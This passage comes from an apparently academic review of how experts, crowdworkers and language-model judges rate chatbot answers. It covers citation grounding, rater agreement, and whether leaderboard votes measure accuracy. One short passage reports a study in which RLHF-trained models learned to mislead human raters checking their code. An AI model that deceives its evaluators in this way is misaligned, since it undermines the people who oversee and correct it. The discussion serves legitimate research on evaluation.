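Their analysis also covers 100 cases in which voters rejected both answers or voted against one of the top three models. Misrepresenting the cited papers was among the five most common problems. Some voters may have noticed this, but the analysts identified the problems after the votes, so we don't know what the voters were reacting to.

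### Other differences from an open voting site

Expertise was only one of the differences between SciArena and Search Arena. SciArena also trained its researchers, and the same training might make people without a research background more careful too.

The two models in each SciArena comparison also worked from the same retrieved papers. On Search Arena, each model did its own searching, so voters may have preferred answers with more citations partly because those answers were better researched. That explanation is much weaker when both models have the same 30 texts, so we would expect a smaller coefficient for the number of citations in SciArena even if the voters had been the same people.

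Zhao and colleagues also removed most differences in formatting. They told the models to write plain text, then had another model strip any remaining Markdown and move citations to the ends of sentences. Voters who can't choose by headings or bold type have more reason to read the text. The uniform formatting may also have contributed to the small coefficient for length, which was less than half of Search Arena's.

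Finally, the questions were different. A researcher asking about the current state of a field may want to read or cite the papers, so irrelevant ones are a nuisance, while someone asking a chatbot for a recommendation may not care about the links.

To isolate the effect of expertise, an experimenter could give researchers and crowdworkers the same training and the same pairs of answers. Some answers should contain citation errors that a specialist couldn't recognise from memory, such as a wrong sample size. Otherwise the experts could do better just by knowing more, without checking more.

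### Do researchers like more citations or fewer?

*On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* reanalysed 12,249 of the 12,283 votes with a winner in SciArena's first release and came to a different conclusion about the number of citations. It also covered 169 votes from *ResearchQA* (2025), a collection of research questions and answers for which people with PhD-level expertise compared answers in eight fields. Natural language processing, the field that studies language models, supplied 68 of ResearchQA's preference labels, more than any other field.

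The reanalysis used mixed-effects models, regressions that let baselines and effects vary between groups. For example, a chatbot can be better at one type of question than at another, and the effect of length can differ between pairs of chatbots. The table shows how many percentage points an answer's chance of winning changes when a feature increases by one standard deviation relative to the other answer.

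| Feature of the answer | SciArena (95% interval) | ResearchQA (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Diversity of citations | +1.8 (0.1 to 3.5) | +11.7 (5.3 to 18.0) |
| Number of citations | −3.5 (−5.3 to −1.8) | −6.5 (−12.9 to −0.1) |
| Mismatched citations | – | −10.1 (−17.0 to −3.2) |
| Length | −1.2 (−3.4 to 1.0) | +21.4 (13.9 to 29.0) |
| Content missing from the other answer | +4.2 (1.0 to 7.4) | −0.2 (−8.7 to 8.2) |

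For SciArena, Zhao and colleagues found a coefficient of 0.039, which means that a one-unit increase in citations raises the chance of winning by about one percentage point. In the reanalysis, more citations lower that chance by 3.5 points. The votes are nearly the same, so the disagreement must come mainly from how the two analyses treat those votes.

One difference is that the reanalysis controls for the diversity of citations, measured as their entropy, −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the share of an answer's citations that go to a given paper. An answer that cites four papers once each scores 2. If it cites each of them twice, it has eight citations but still scores 2, while an answer that cites eight papers once each scores 3. With diversity held constant, an answer can gain citations mostly by repeating papers it already cites. Researchers could dislike such repeats and still welcome a citation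 to a new paper.

Diversity can't be the whole explanation, though. Even if an answer with one standard deviation more citations always had one standard deviation more diversity, leaving diversity out of the regression would raise the estimated effect of citation count by only 1.8 points, to −1.7.

Controlling for content could explain more of the difference. Answers that cite more papers probably also contain more information that the other answer lacks, and researchers liked such information. If the regression doesn't measure content separately, the citation coefficient includes some of content's effect. But the features in the reanalysis weren't strongly correlated with one another, so even both controls together may not reverse the coefficient's sign.

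The rest could come from the controls for differences between models and questions, or from how each analysis scaled the counts. The SciArena votes are public, so anyone could check by adding the controls one at a time.

Both estimates are small, and neither supports the idea that researchers simply vote for the answer with more citations. However, the reanalysis didn't include whether the cited papers support the claims, so it doesn't test the SciArena result that matters most for source-checking, which is the difference between supporting and other citations. That difference is worth testing with the same controls, since the effect of citation count changed sign depending on which were used.

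### Visible errors in the reference list

ResearchQA's answers usually had numbered citations and a reference list at the end. A minority of answers had citations that were missing from the list, or listed references that the text never cited. Answers with more of these mismatches were less likely to win.

This is a sensible reaction if voters noticed the mismatches, since a missing reference may be invented. But they could notice them without opening a source, by comparing the citation numbers with the reference list. This only checks whether the answer is consistent with itself, and a citation can pass the check and still lead to a paper that says something else.

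The result also depends on answers from only two models, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the regression didn't include which model wrote each answer. If voters preferred one model because it explained things better, any feature more common in its answers would look like a reason for the preference. This could affect the results for mismatches and diversity, as well as the very large effect of length. The problem is smaller for SciArena because its votes cover 23 models.

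According to the reanalysis, the human raters had access to the cited sources, but it doesn't report how often they used them. The four language models that judged the same answers had no access. They still preferred answers with more diverse citations, more strongly than people did on SciArena, and none significantly penalised mismatches.

The researchers then altered the reference lists shown to the model judges without changing the answers. Shuffling the words in the titles or changing the years made the judges choose the answer with the altered list 6 to 20 points less often. Swapping the links, so that each title had another paper's link, made them choose it only 2 to 4 points less often. The judges couldn't open the links, which would have immediately shown a person the mismatch.

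Model judges without access to sources are also a limited substitute for expert voters. In a test on 2,000 SciArena votes, o3 saw only the question and the answers, and it picked the same answer as the researcher 65% of the time. In a separate sample, a second researcher from a closely related field agreed with the first 82% of the time. The researchers' access to the papers could explain part of this gap, but so could their knowledge of the field or shared tastes.

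### Experts who want more references

Experts do seem to reward the number of citations in some tasks. *OmniScientist* (2025) describes ScienceArena, which is separate from SciArena. Invited PhD students and faculty members use it to compare automated research systems on tasks such as reviewing the literature or proposing ideas.

For literature reviews, answers with more citations got higher preference scores, even if they discussed each paper only briefly. Answers that cited fewer but more important works often lost, although they could offer deeper analysis. The caption to one example, in which one answer cites only five works, describes the effect of citation count on votes as "almost decisive", especially when the difference is large.

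*OmniScientist* gives no vote counts or coefficients to support this, so we can't tell how large the effect was or whether longer answers explain it. The preference is also easier to justify here than for an ordinary question, because a literature review is supposed to tell the reader what has been written, and one with five references probably leaves out a lot. A reader can see this from the list, but checking whether the review describes the papers correctly would take much longer.

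When the systems reviewed individual papers, these voters preferred concise reviews that focused on the most important strengths and weaknesses, so they didn't reward quantity in every task.

### What experts and crowdworkers say about facts

Written reasons allow a more direct comparison between experts and crowdworkers. In *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering*, Xu, Song and colleagues (2023) hired experts in seven fields, including biology, law and history, each with at least a bachelor's degree and work experience in their field. The experts compared answers written by GPT-3 or by people to questions from Reddit. They explained each choice in a paragraph and spent 15 to 30 minutes on each question.

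The researchers read 50 of these explanations and 50 that crowdworkers had written for WebGPT, an earlier OpenAI system that answered questions by searching the web. Experts mentioned factuality in 36 of their explanations, more often than anything else, and crowdworkers mentioned it in 20 of theirs.

The experts didn't necessarily check more than the crowdworkers, who could look at the documents behind the answers and generally judged factuality by whether those documents supported a statement. These checks covered only part of each answer. The experts received only the question and the two answers, though they had enough time to look things up. One expert rejected an answer about blood clots partly because it wrongly implied that blood thinners break clots down, an error a medically trained reader could notice without a source.

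So experts may be better at judging whether an answer is factual but no more likely to check whether it is grounded. If the source document is out of date, for example, an expert might rightly reject an answer that a careful crowdworker would accept because it matches the document.

The difference between 36 and 20 may also overstate how much more the experts cared about facts. The experts' explanations were about three times as long on average, so they had more room to mention everything they considered. The crowdworkers' explanations were optional, and the two groups judged different answers to different questions.

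Raters can also mention factuality without basing their choice on it. Xu and colleagues separately recorded which considerations decided each choice. Ease of understanding was the most common, and it was equally common among experts and crowdworkers. Experts were more likely than crowdworkers to base their choice on completeness (12 explanations against 6), while crowdworkers more often chose based on conciseness or specific details.

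Because the two groups judged different questions, their choices can't show which group was better at picking accurate answers. The experts did choose the longer answer more often, in 68% of their choices. The WebGPT crowdworkers chose it 57% of the time between two model answers and 52% of the time between a model's answer and a person's. The experts may have chosen longer answers because those answers were more complete, which fits their explanations.

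Wu and Aji's experiment comes closer to a fair comparison, because people with master's degrees and crowdworkers judged the same altered answers. The more educated group reacted more strongly to major errors, but neither group had a source to check. The difference was again in what people noticed or cared about, not in how often they opened documents.

### Agreement between experts

People often take high agreement as a sign of careful judgement. In a sample of 400 pairs from SciArena, 82% of researchers' votes matched a second researcher's, and 94% matched the same researcher's vote when they judged the pair again at least two weeks later.

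Together, these results suggest that carelessness caused little of the disagreement. If each researcher had a settled preference in every pair but voted against it by mistake 3% of the time, their repeated votes would match about 94% of the time. Two researchers with the same preferences would also agree about 94% of the time. For agreement between researchers to fall to 82%, their settled preferences would have to differ on about 14% of the pairs. However, some voters may have remembered their earlier votes, which would make them look more consistent than they were.

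Consistent voters may still not have read the papers, since a person who always voted for the longer answer would be perfectly consistent too.

Experts also agree much less in some other studies. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (Hwang, Naik and colleagues, 2026), five experts, four with PhDs, ranked long computer science reports written by several systems. The experts agreed on 55% of their overall preferences, partly because they could declare ties, which makes agreement by chance less likely. The paper also lists agreement rates from other expert studies, including 68% for one collection of scientific questions and 84% for ResearchQA.

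The experts in this study were paid about $31 an hour and took 45 to 50 minutes to read and rank three reports. That is about 15 minutes per report, which leaves little time to open the cited papers. Hwang and colleagues told them to read each report and rank the reports by their own preferences. The experts judged citations in a separate task, with instructions to consult the evidence carefully, and even then they checked only five to eight central claims in each report.

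## Do raters check when the task tells them to?

Most of the raters described so far only had to say which answer they preferred, so it was up to them whether to check the source. Researchers can instead ask raters directly whether the source supports the answer. Crowdworkers can judge this well, but in the studies where they did, the researchers had put a lot of work into selecting and training them.

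### A protocol for judging support

In *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) at Google developed a protocol that several later studies borrow from. They call an answer "attributable to identified sources" if a listener would accept the sentence "According to the source, ..." with the answer's full meaning filled in. Suppose someone asks how old George Harrison was when his album *Wonderwall Music* came out, and the system replies "25 years old". The rater judges the claim "According to the source, George Harrison was 25 years old when *Wonderwall Music* was released." If the source gives only his date of birth and the release date, the rater has to calculate his age.

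The rater first sees the conversation and the answer, but not the source, and judges whether all of the information in the answer is understandable. If the rater says no, the task ends. If the rater says yes, the rater then sees the source and judges whether it fully supports all of that information. One unsupported detail is enough for a no, and so is wording that misrepresents the source.

Rashkin and colleagues hid the source at first because readers who can already see it tend to use it to fill in whatever an unclear answer leaves out. The second question is deliberately limited to whether the source supports the answer, so an irrelevant answer passes if it is supported. The protocol therefore measures whether an answer is grounded, not whether it is faithful in the stricter sense used by Chiesurin and colleagues.

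Raters can't finish this task without judging whether the source supports the answer, but they could click "yes" without reading it. One comparison suggests that these raters did read the source. Some systems could see the source document when they wrote their answers, and others saw only the conversation. Raters judged that the source supported 69–88% of the understandable answers from each system in the first group, and 22–25% from each system in the second. They could have recognized some unsupported answers without the source, such as those that repeated an earlier reply, but they probably couldn't have produced such a large gap without looking at it.

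These raters were nine full-time annotators in Hyderabad who worked under a project manager. In a pilot round they had to justify every rating in writing, and the researchers used the justifications to find common mistakes and revise the instructions. The raters spent an average of 375 seconds on each answer in a conversation during the pilot, 137 seconds at the start of the main work, and 73 seconds by the end. Much of the first drop happened because they no longer had to write justifications. They still spent 264 seconds on each news summary at the end, because the articles were longer.

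Pairs of annotators agreed on 89% of their verdicts about support, both for conversational answers and for summaries. They agreed somewhat less with two of the researchers, who had discussed 50 examples of each kind (78% for conversational answers and 86% for summaries). When the two groups disagreed, the annotators were usually more lenient. In one example, the answer named John Mayer as the creator of a charity fund, but the matching sentence in the passage named only "Mayer". The annotators accepted the answer, but the researchers weren't sure that both names referred to the same person. Disagreements like this are about how strict to be, so they aren't evidence of careless reading.

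Rashkin and colleagues warn that the task requires close reading, which is hard to get on crowdsourcing platforms that reward speed and low cost. Their annotators had steady jobs and months of experience with related work, so the results don't show what a typical crowdworker would do.

### From ignoring the source to checking it

*Wizard of Wikipedia* is a collection of conversations between pairs of crowdworkers. One worker, the "wizard", sees a short piece of Wikipedia text before each reply and can choose whether to use it. For *On the Origin of Hallucinations in Conversational Models*, Dziri, Milton and colleagues (2022) had two linguistics students compare 200 of the wizards' replies with the text. They found that 19.7% were entirely unsupported and another 42.3% were partly unsupported.

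About half of the unsupported replies expressed opinions, feelings or personal experiences, which are normal in a friendly chat. The wizards weren't necessarily doing the task badly, since nobody had told them to stick to the text. But the result shows that crowdworkers often set aside a source in front of them when the task allows it.

Dziri and colleagues then asked workers on Mechanical Turk to label 4,000 replies from the same collection. The researchers split the judgement into simple questions, starting with whether the reply contained anything that the text didn't support. If it did, they asked what kind of information this was and whether the text supported the rest of the reply. Workers had to pass a 14-question test and then a pilot round, and the researchers inspected their work every day. Only four workers labelled the 4,000 replies.

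The workers' agreement was lower than the students' (0.75 against 0.89, on a scale where 0 is chance), but still substantial. The workers found unsupported content in 74.4% of the replies. The students found it in 62%, with a margin of error of about 7 points, so the workers were probably stricter. We would expect people who approve answers without reading them to be less strict.

The task was also easy for its kind, because the Wikipedia texts averaged only 27 words. Dziri and colleagues examined two other collections whose sources averaged 215 and 300 words, but gave those only to the students, partly because the short texts were quicker to work with.

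For FaithDial, Dziri and colleagues had workers rewrite the unsupported replies to rely only on the text. Preparing the workers took several months. They received detailed examples of the terms in the instructions, took the 20-question test, and did a pilot round of about 60 tasks. The researchers emailed workers examples of how to fix their mistakes, and removed those whose work stayed poor. After several more trial rounds, the main work began. A linguistics student then reviewed about ten tasks per worker every day and rejected bad ones. Ten workers remained at the end, earning about $17 to $18 an hour.

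Three new workers checked 500 of the edited replies and found 94.4% faithful to the text, compared with only 20.9% in the original conversations. Mechanical Turk workers wrote both versions from the same texts, so the limits of crowdworkers in general can't explain why the original wizards neglected the source.

It is less clear what made the difference. The FaithDial workers had explicit instructions, but they had also passed a long selection process, got regular feedback, and edited existing replies instead of chatting. A researcher who copied only the instructions might get much worse results.

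### When asking is not enough

In *Real-World Summarization*, Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood (2025) asked crowdworkers directly whether hotels' descriptions supported "highlights", short statements that a language model had written to advertise the hotels. The results were poor. Each of 124 Prolific workers compared ten highlights with the descriptions and marked any words they thought were incorrect, misleading or impossible to check. Two of the ten were attention checks, one of which paired a description of a hotel in Dubai with a highlight about views across the Hudson River.

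Only 24% of the workers passed both checks. The researchers had taken reasonable precautions, including three pilot studies, a minimum approval rate, and a bonus for passing that raised pay from £8 to £12.60 an hour. If the two checks were equally hard and their results were independent, workers had about a 49% chance of passing each one.

The workers' most common mistake was marking too much. The researchers' colleagues reviewed 60 marked passages and found no error in 32 of them. Schmidtová and colleagues suspect that workers who couldn't quickly find information in the description assumed it wasn't there. The problem was worse with longer descriptions, even though the instructions encouraged workers to search the page with Ctrl+F. Workers in the study by Hosking and colleagues mostly missed errors instead. People who don't read the source carefully can make either mistake. Which one is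 more common may depend on whether the task makes it easier to report an error or to find nothing wrong.

Marking exact words may also have been too demanding. In an earlier collection of judgements on the same kind of highlight, workers only had to say which type of error, if any, it contained. About two thirds of those judgements (19 to 22 of the 30 on each highlight) came from workers who had passed an attention check, although they had only one check to pass.

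Gienapp and colleagues left factual correctness and consistency with sources out of their crowd comparisons. Including them would have been hard in the time workers spent. Workers took 25 minutes on average to compare 15 pairs of answers, or 100 seconds per pair. Each answer was about 250 words long, so workers would have had to read 300 words a minute just to get through both, with no time left for the seven questions about them. The researchers accepted any questionnaire that took at least ten minutes, or 20 seconds per answer, which they estimated was enough for a fast reader to get through about half an answer.

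The experienced annotators in Hyderabad needed 264 seconds to check one summary against one article. At that pace, checking both answers in a pair would take almost nine minutes, more than five times as long as the workers spent. At the $13.20 an hour that Gienapp and colleagues paid, one person's judgement of one pair would then cost about $1.94 instead of 37 cents. Checking would probably take even longer, because the answers drew on up to 20 passages.

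For the seven qualities they did include, Gienapp and colleagues consider the crowd's comparisons reliable. Agreement averaged only 0.19 at first but rose to 0.41 after they removed roughly the least competent quarter of workers. That rise somewhat overstates the improvement, because they estimated competence from how well a worker's votes matched everyone else's, and removing people who disagree will usually raise agreement. Still, when workers scored single answers instead of comparing pairs, agreement was only 0.21 after the same correction. Comparisons seem to be a good way to collect consistent opinions about qualities such as coverage and coherence, which readers can judge from the answers alone.

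In *Efficiency and Effectiveness of LLM-Based Summarization of Evidence in Crowdsourced Fact-Checking*, Roitero, Wright and colleagues (2025) asked 200 Americans to rate political statements on the six-level scale of the website PolitiFact, which runs from "Pants on Fire" to "True". As evidence for judging each statement, half of the participants could open full web pages, and the other half got summaries of those pages written by a language model.

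Individual ratings were identical to PolitiFact's 31% of the time in both groups, compared with 17% for random guessing. They were off by an average of 1.27 levels with full pages and 1.30 with summaries. The statements were spread evenly over the six levels, so a person who always chose one of the two middle levels would have been off by 1.5 on average. Averaging the ratings of the five people who judged each statement reduced the error to about one level.

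Even with the evidence supplied and a direct question about truth, these workers did only a little better than if they had given the same answer every time. But the task is harder than checking an answer against one passage, because web pages can disagree and the line between "Half True" and "Mostly True" is blurry. The study also had no group without evidence, so we don't know how much the evidence helped. *In Crowd Veritas* (Soprano, 2023), a thesis based on several such studies, concludes more positively that crowdworkers' judgements often align with those of experts and improve with experience.

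The summaries are a promising way to help workers who lack time. Participants who got them worked faster, with no significant difference in errors. But a summary may leave out the one sentence that contradicts the claim, and a worker who reads only the summary can't notice the contradiction.

### Making support count

Asking raters separately whether an answer is supported records their judgment on that point, and Hosking and colleagues' results suggest that it also makes errors count for more in overall scores. But raters don't have to base their votes on that judgment, and the annotators in *MTRAG* often seem not to have done so.

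Researchers can also require raters to show their evidence, for example by selecting the sentence in the source that supports the answer. That makes a careless "yes" easy to catch. It works less well for a "no", because there is no sentence to select when the information is missing. The hotel workers' main problem was wrongly reporting that information was missing. When Google's FACTS project, a group of factuality tests, prepared its questions, annotators had to find a Wikipedia page that confirmed each answer, and the question was dropped if they couldn't (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025, *The FACTS Leaderboard*). None of these studies compared the same task with and without required evidence, so we don't know how much the requirement improves checking.

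Another option is to make the chatbot supply the evidence. GopherCite, a DeepMind system, gave each answer with a word-for-word quote from a web page. In *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022) showed raters two such answers, asked whether each was plausible and whether its quote supported it, and then asked which answer they preferred. They told raters to mark an answer as supported only if the quote was enough to convince them that the whole answer was true. They chose this design partly because reading a quote takes much less time than reading a page.

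Menick and colleagues first trained the model on examples, using only answers that raters had marked as both plausible and supported. They later trained it with a reward model that predicted raters' preferences and, as an additional task, the two labels, so support was only one of several influences at this stage.

Treating a quality as a condition rather than an influence can change which answer wins. Suppose raters score two answers from 1 to 5 on three qualities.

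| | Informative | Clear | Supported | Average | Average if support counts double |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 5 | 5 | 3 | 4.33 | 4.00 |
| Answer B | 3 | 2 | 5 | 3.33 | 3.75 |

Answer A has the higher average score, even if support counts double. But if an answer must be fully supported before its other qualities count, A is disqualified and B wins. With any fixed weights, an answer that is attractive enough in other ways can make up for some lack of support, which requiring full support first would prevent.

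The votes in the 2023 experiment show how much this could matter. Workers chose GPT-3 without retrieval 559 times and the baseline 539 times. If we count only votes for answers that the annotators had labelled faithful, the baseline wins by 451 to 186. DPR+GPT-3 still beats the baseline under this rule, but by 459 to 354 instead of 883 to 417. However, workers might have voted differently if they had known that unfaithful answers would not count.

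A condition also has a drawback, because it treats a small slip like a complete fabrication. In one of the FACTS tests, which asks models about images, an answer described a mural well and included all the essential facts, but it failed because it said the artist's name was in white on the mural, when the name was in black below it. Many people would reasonably prefer that answer to a vaguer one with no mistakes.

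Requiring answers to be grounded can encourage vagueness, because an answer that says almost nothing is easy to support. FACTS Grounding, the part of the project that tests whether answers stick to a document, has a second condition to prevent this. In *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard*, Jacovi, Wang and colleagues (2025) give models a document and a request, and tell them to use only the document. Language models judge the answers, first disqualifying any that don't really address the request, such as a summary which says only that wind energy is clean but "has some challenges too". An answer that passes this test counts as correct only if every claim in it is grounded, regardless of its style or popularity.

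In Cheng and colleagues' December 2025 results, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 74.2% on this test and OpenAI's o3 scored 36.2%, the second-lowest of 15 models. Yet o3 topped SciArena's ranking, which was based on researchers' votes. The tasks were different, and o3's detailed answers gave it more chances to break a rule that covers the whole answer, so the researchers weren't necessarily wrong to like it. But a model can clearly do very well in researchers' votes and badly on this test.

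### Can models do the checking instead?

Close reading by people is slow and expensive, so many evaluations now use language models instead. Jacovi and colleagues chose the instructions for their judge models by testing different versions on about 400 answers that people had already labelled. The table gives the error rates with the chosen instructions.

| Judge | Ungrounded answers that passed | Grounded answers that failed |
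|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 45% | 11% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 56% | 5% |
| GPT-4o | 32% | 17% |

Like people, the model judges found more errors when the task made them look at the details. When they gave one verdict on the whole response, they accepted 73% to 95% of the ungrounded answers. When they were told to examine individual spans of text, they accepted 21% to 79%, but they also rejected more of the grounded answers.

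With one set of instructions, GPT-4o's overall accuracy was about 85%, even though it passed 94% of the ungrounded answers. Most of the answers in the test were grounded, so a judge that approved everything would have scored about as well.

Errors of this size make it less effective to require support before an answer can compete. Suppose a judge with GPT-4o's error rates in the table screens two answers, an attractive but ungrounded one and a plainer grounded one. The judge accepts the ungrounded answer 32% of the time, and that answer then wins on style. The grounded answer wins only if the judge accepts it and rejects its rival, which happens 56% of the time if the two verdicts are independent. The judge rejects both in the remaining 12% of cases. This is still much better than a vote in which hardly anyone checks grounding.

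Such errors also shrink the differences between systems. If 90% of one system's answers are grounded and 70% of another's, this judge would mark about 78% and 68% as grounded, so a 20-point gap would look like a 10-point gap. The order would still be right as long as the judge makes the same kinds of mistakes about both systems. If one system's writing style misleads the judge more often, the order could change.

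These judges are old, and Cheng and colleagues have since replaced them with better ones. More recent studies suggest that current models can agree with people on single claims almost as often as people agree with each other. In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026), two people and three models (Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast) judged whether sources supported the claims in answers. The models agreed with the first person on 90% to 95% of claims and with the second on 80% to 90%. The two people agreed with each other on 88% of the 49 claims they both judged, so a model could hardly have done much better. GPT-5.2 flagged 12 claims that the second person accepted, apparently because it was stricter about overstatement.

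High agreement on claims doesn't guarantee good verdicts on whole answers, because errors accumulate across claims. If a judge wrongly flags 5% of supported claims, and its mistakes are independent, a fully supported answer with ten claims has only about a 60% chance of passing.

*Unjamming Deferrals* (2026) describes a chatbot that answers students' questions about university policy. GPT-5.4 and human raters scored the groundedness of its answers from 0 to 2. Their averages were almost the same (1.67 and 1.63), but their agreement on individual answers was only moderate (0.40 on a scale where 0 is chance), so they must often have objected to different answers. A judge like this may be good enough to estimate a system's overall groundedness, but it would be a poor way to choose between two answers.

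Model judges also disagree with one another. For *CanLegalRAGBench* (2026), which tests answers about Canadian court cases, two other models judged individual claims that a Gemini model had already judged. Their verdicts correlated with Gemini's at 0.68 and 0.73.

Even a perfect check that an answer is supported by its source wouldn't show that the answer is true, because it may closely follow the wrong source. In the same test, Gemini scored 0.78 for groundedness and 0.58 for accuracy when it answered from the correct documents. When it had to rely on whatever the search found, groundedness hardly changed (0.77), but accuracy fell to 0.43.

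A model's verdict could also assist raters rather than replace them. The voting page could highlight claims the model flags as possibly unsupported, next to the most relevant sentences from the source, so that a rater would have only a few lines to compare. The main danger is that raters would accept the highlighting without checking it and repeat the model's mistakes. An experimenter could test for this by highlighting some supported claims and leaving some unsupported ones unmarked, then counting how often raters notice the errors.

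## Can a preference score stand for the quality of an answer?

Chatbot Arena and similar sites don't ask voters separately whether an answer's claims are supported. They turn the votes into one score per model, which readers tend to treat as a measure of answer quality. Whether they should depends on two properties that are easy to confuse.

Reliability is the extent to which a measurement gives the same result when someone repeats it, for example with different raters. Construct validity is the extent to which a score measures what people take it to measure. Five people who count the words in an answer will agree almost perfectly, but they can't tell from the count whether the answer is true.

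### Raters can agree and still be wrong

Agreement in the 2023 preference experiment was fairly high. Chiesurin and colleagues report that a majority of the five workers made the same choice on 86.4% of the items comparing DPR+GPT-3 with the baseline, although 48% of the DPR+GPT-3 answers that workers selected were unfaithful. Majority agreement was 77.6% when the alternative was GPT-3 without retrieval and 90% when it was a human answer.

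Majorities also form easily when one option is popular. If workers had ignored the answers and chosen at random in the same overall proportions, at least three of the five would still have made the same choice on about 67% of the items, assuming the paper counted "both" and "neither" as separate choices. The 86.4% therefore shows some real agreement, but less than it seems to.

Figures in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) allow a more direct comparison of agreement and accuracy. Ten students with Python experience judged whether programs written by a language model were correct. Their verdicts correlated at 0.63 with one another but only 0.49 with the programs' actual correctness, which the researchers established by running a full set of tests on each program.

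If the students had made independent mistakes, the second figure should have been the higher one, at about 0.79 (the square root of 0.63), because a noisy verdict is normally closer to the truth than to another noisy verdict. The students must therefore have shared some of their mistakes. In a pilot study, they often relied on a few simple tests, 2.4 per program on average, and avoided complicated inputs. This may explain the shared mistakes, since people who test programs this way will tend to miss the same bugs.

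Low agreement doesn't prove that raters were careless, because careful people can want different things from an answer to an open-ended question. For *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2025) asked four computer science students to compare answers to questions such as how to improve the education system. The students had unlimited time and could ask the researchers for clarification. Their agreement on qualities such as reasoning and organisation ranged from −0.12 to 0.27, where 0 is the level expected by chance.

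A leaderboard can be reliable even when individual voters disagree, because random differences average out. A 70% win rate has a margin of error of about 9 percentage points with 100 votes and less than one point with 10,000. But more votes don't correct a mistake that most voters share, and the confidence interval beside a score doesn't account for it.

### How much checking would change a ranking?

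An invented example shows how far a score can depend on whether raters check. Models A and B are equally well grounded on 70% of questions. On the other 30%, only A's answer is grounded. B writes more attractively and wins 70% of votes, except when a rater checks one of the pairs where only A is grounded. In that case, A wins. If raters check a share c of all pairs, chosen at random, then

B's win rate = 0.7 × (1 − 0.3c)

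B wins 70% of votes if raters check no pairs, 67.9% if they check a tenth, 59.5% if they check half, and 49% if they check all of them. B therefore stays ahead unless raters check more than about 95% of pairs, even though its answers are never better grounded than A's and are often worse.

If B's style wins a share w of unchecked votes and the models differ in grounding on a share d of pairs, A takes the lead when c exceeds a threshold of (1 − 1/(2w)) / d.

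| Votes B wins through style | Grounding differs on 10% of pairs | On 30% | On 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 91% | 30% | 18% |
| 60% | B always leads | 56% | 33% |
| 70% | B always leads | 95% | 57% |
| 80% | B always leads | B always leads | 75% |

Moderate checking is enough for the better-grounded model to score higher if the two models are almost equally attractive and differ a lot in grounding. If the other model is much more attractive and grounding rarely differs, it scores higher even when raters check perfectly. That could be the right result, because people may reasonably accept one more unsupported answer in ten in return for clearer writing in the rest.

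The result also depends on other assumptions. If only half of the checks lead to a vote for A, because raters miss the problem or don't mind it, B still wins 59.5% of votes even when everyone checks. But raters who could tell which pairs needed a check could reach the threshold by checking about 29% of all pairs instead of 95%. Some ungrounded answers also look implausible, so A would win some votes without any checking.

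If nobody in the example checks grounding, B wins 70% of votes whether it is less grounded than A on 30% of questions or on none. Because the votes would be the same in both cases, no statistical method can determine from the votes alone which case is true.

### What are votes supposed to measure?

Supporters of preference voting can reply that B deserves its lead, because votes were never meant to measure truth. In conference slides on Chatbot Arena, Chiang and colleagues call human satisfaction "the ultimate end-to-end metric". On this view, the person who asked the question is the best judge of which answer helped, and a researcher who overrules the vote replaces that person's priorities with someone else's.

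A preference score can reasonably stand for quality on many of the things people ask chatbots. A request for a birthday message or a recipe has no source to check the answer against. Zhao, Rush and Goyal add that even arbitrary votes on open-ended questions contain information. If people can't choose between two models on many real questions, the ranking should reflect that.

A preference score works less well for questions of fact. A vote records how satisfied someone is just after reading, so it doesn't reflect errors they discover later. People also use the scores as evidence of more than satisfaction. Zhao, Rush and Goyal mention that Google's chief scientist cited a high Chatbot Arena score as evidence that a new model was a success. They also list four automatic benchmarks whose developers defend them by showing that they correlate with Chatbot Arena's votes. If the votes don't reflect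 factual grounding, a benchmark that doesn't measure it can still correlate with them.

Critics of voting say that users want accuracy but can't express this in a quick vote. The best evidence that users want accuracy comes from Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* They analysed a survey in which 1,500 crowdworkers described, in two to five sentences, how a chatbot should behave. Truthfulness appeared in 49% of the descriptions, more than twice as often as any other value. Many people also wanted chatbots to admit uncertainty.

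These wishes seem sincere, but respondents didn't have to give up detail or friendliness to get truthfulness. In the experiment by Bar-Or Nirman and colleagues, most workers preferred an openly false reply to an admission of ignorance. People's choices in a particular case may differ from what they ask for in general.

Respondents also meant different things by truth. Some asked for cited sources or expert consensus, some wanted to hear all sides, and others wanted facts even if unpopular. Only the requests for sources are clearly about grounding. The 49% is approximate, because two people who coded the same sample of descriptions agreed only moderately (0.49 on the same kind of scale).

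Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale examined 50 randomly chosen conversations from the same project to see whether people could act on such wishes. Most were about recommendations, feelings or opinions. Twelve contained factual claims, and nine of those had at least one error. The errors were usually plausible, such as a number that was slightly off or an invented book title by a real author. In two cases, the user picked the option with the most mistakes.

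Two cases can't show how often this happens, especially without a count of how often users picked the most accurate option. But the conversations show why a vote is a poor measure of accuracy. The researchers allowed themselves up to 30 minutes to verify each claim, and few voters would spend that long unpaid. One user caught the chatbot inventing things, but that user was an expert on Italian comics and set out to test it. Another asked about COVID vaccine safety and dismissed the correct replies as propaganda, so some people also reject accurate answers for reasons that more time to check wouldn't change.

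The sample also gives the other side some support. If only 12 of 50 conversations contain factual claims, most votes are about something else, and satisfaction may be a good enough measure for those. But an overall ranking combines the two kinds of conversation, so a model can make up for weak factual answers with pleasant conversation elsewhere.

An experimenter could let people vote, then mark the unsupported claims and let them vote again. This would help distinguish voters who don't care about accuracy from voters who can't see the errors. If many people changed their votes, their original votes would not have reflected what they wanted. If few did, the case for using votes to measure quality would be much stronger.

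### What style control can and can't repair

Another response is to keep the votes and correct the score. In August 2024, LMSYS (2024), the organisation then running Chatbot Arena, published a ranking that controlled for length and formatting. Some ranks changed considerably. GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.1-405B rose. Length had by far the largest effect of the features the ranking controlled for.

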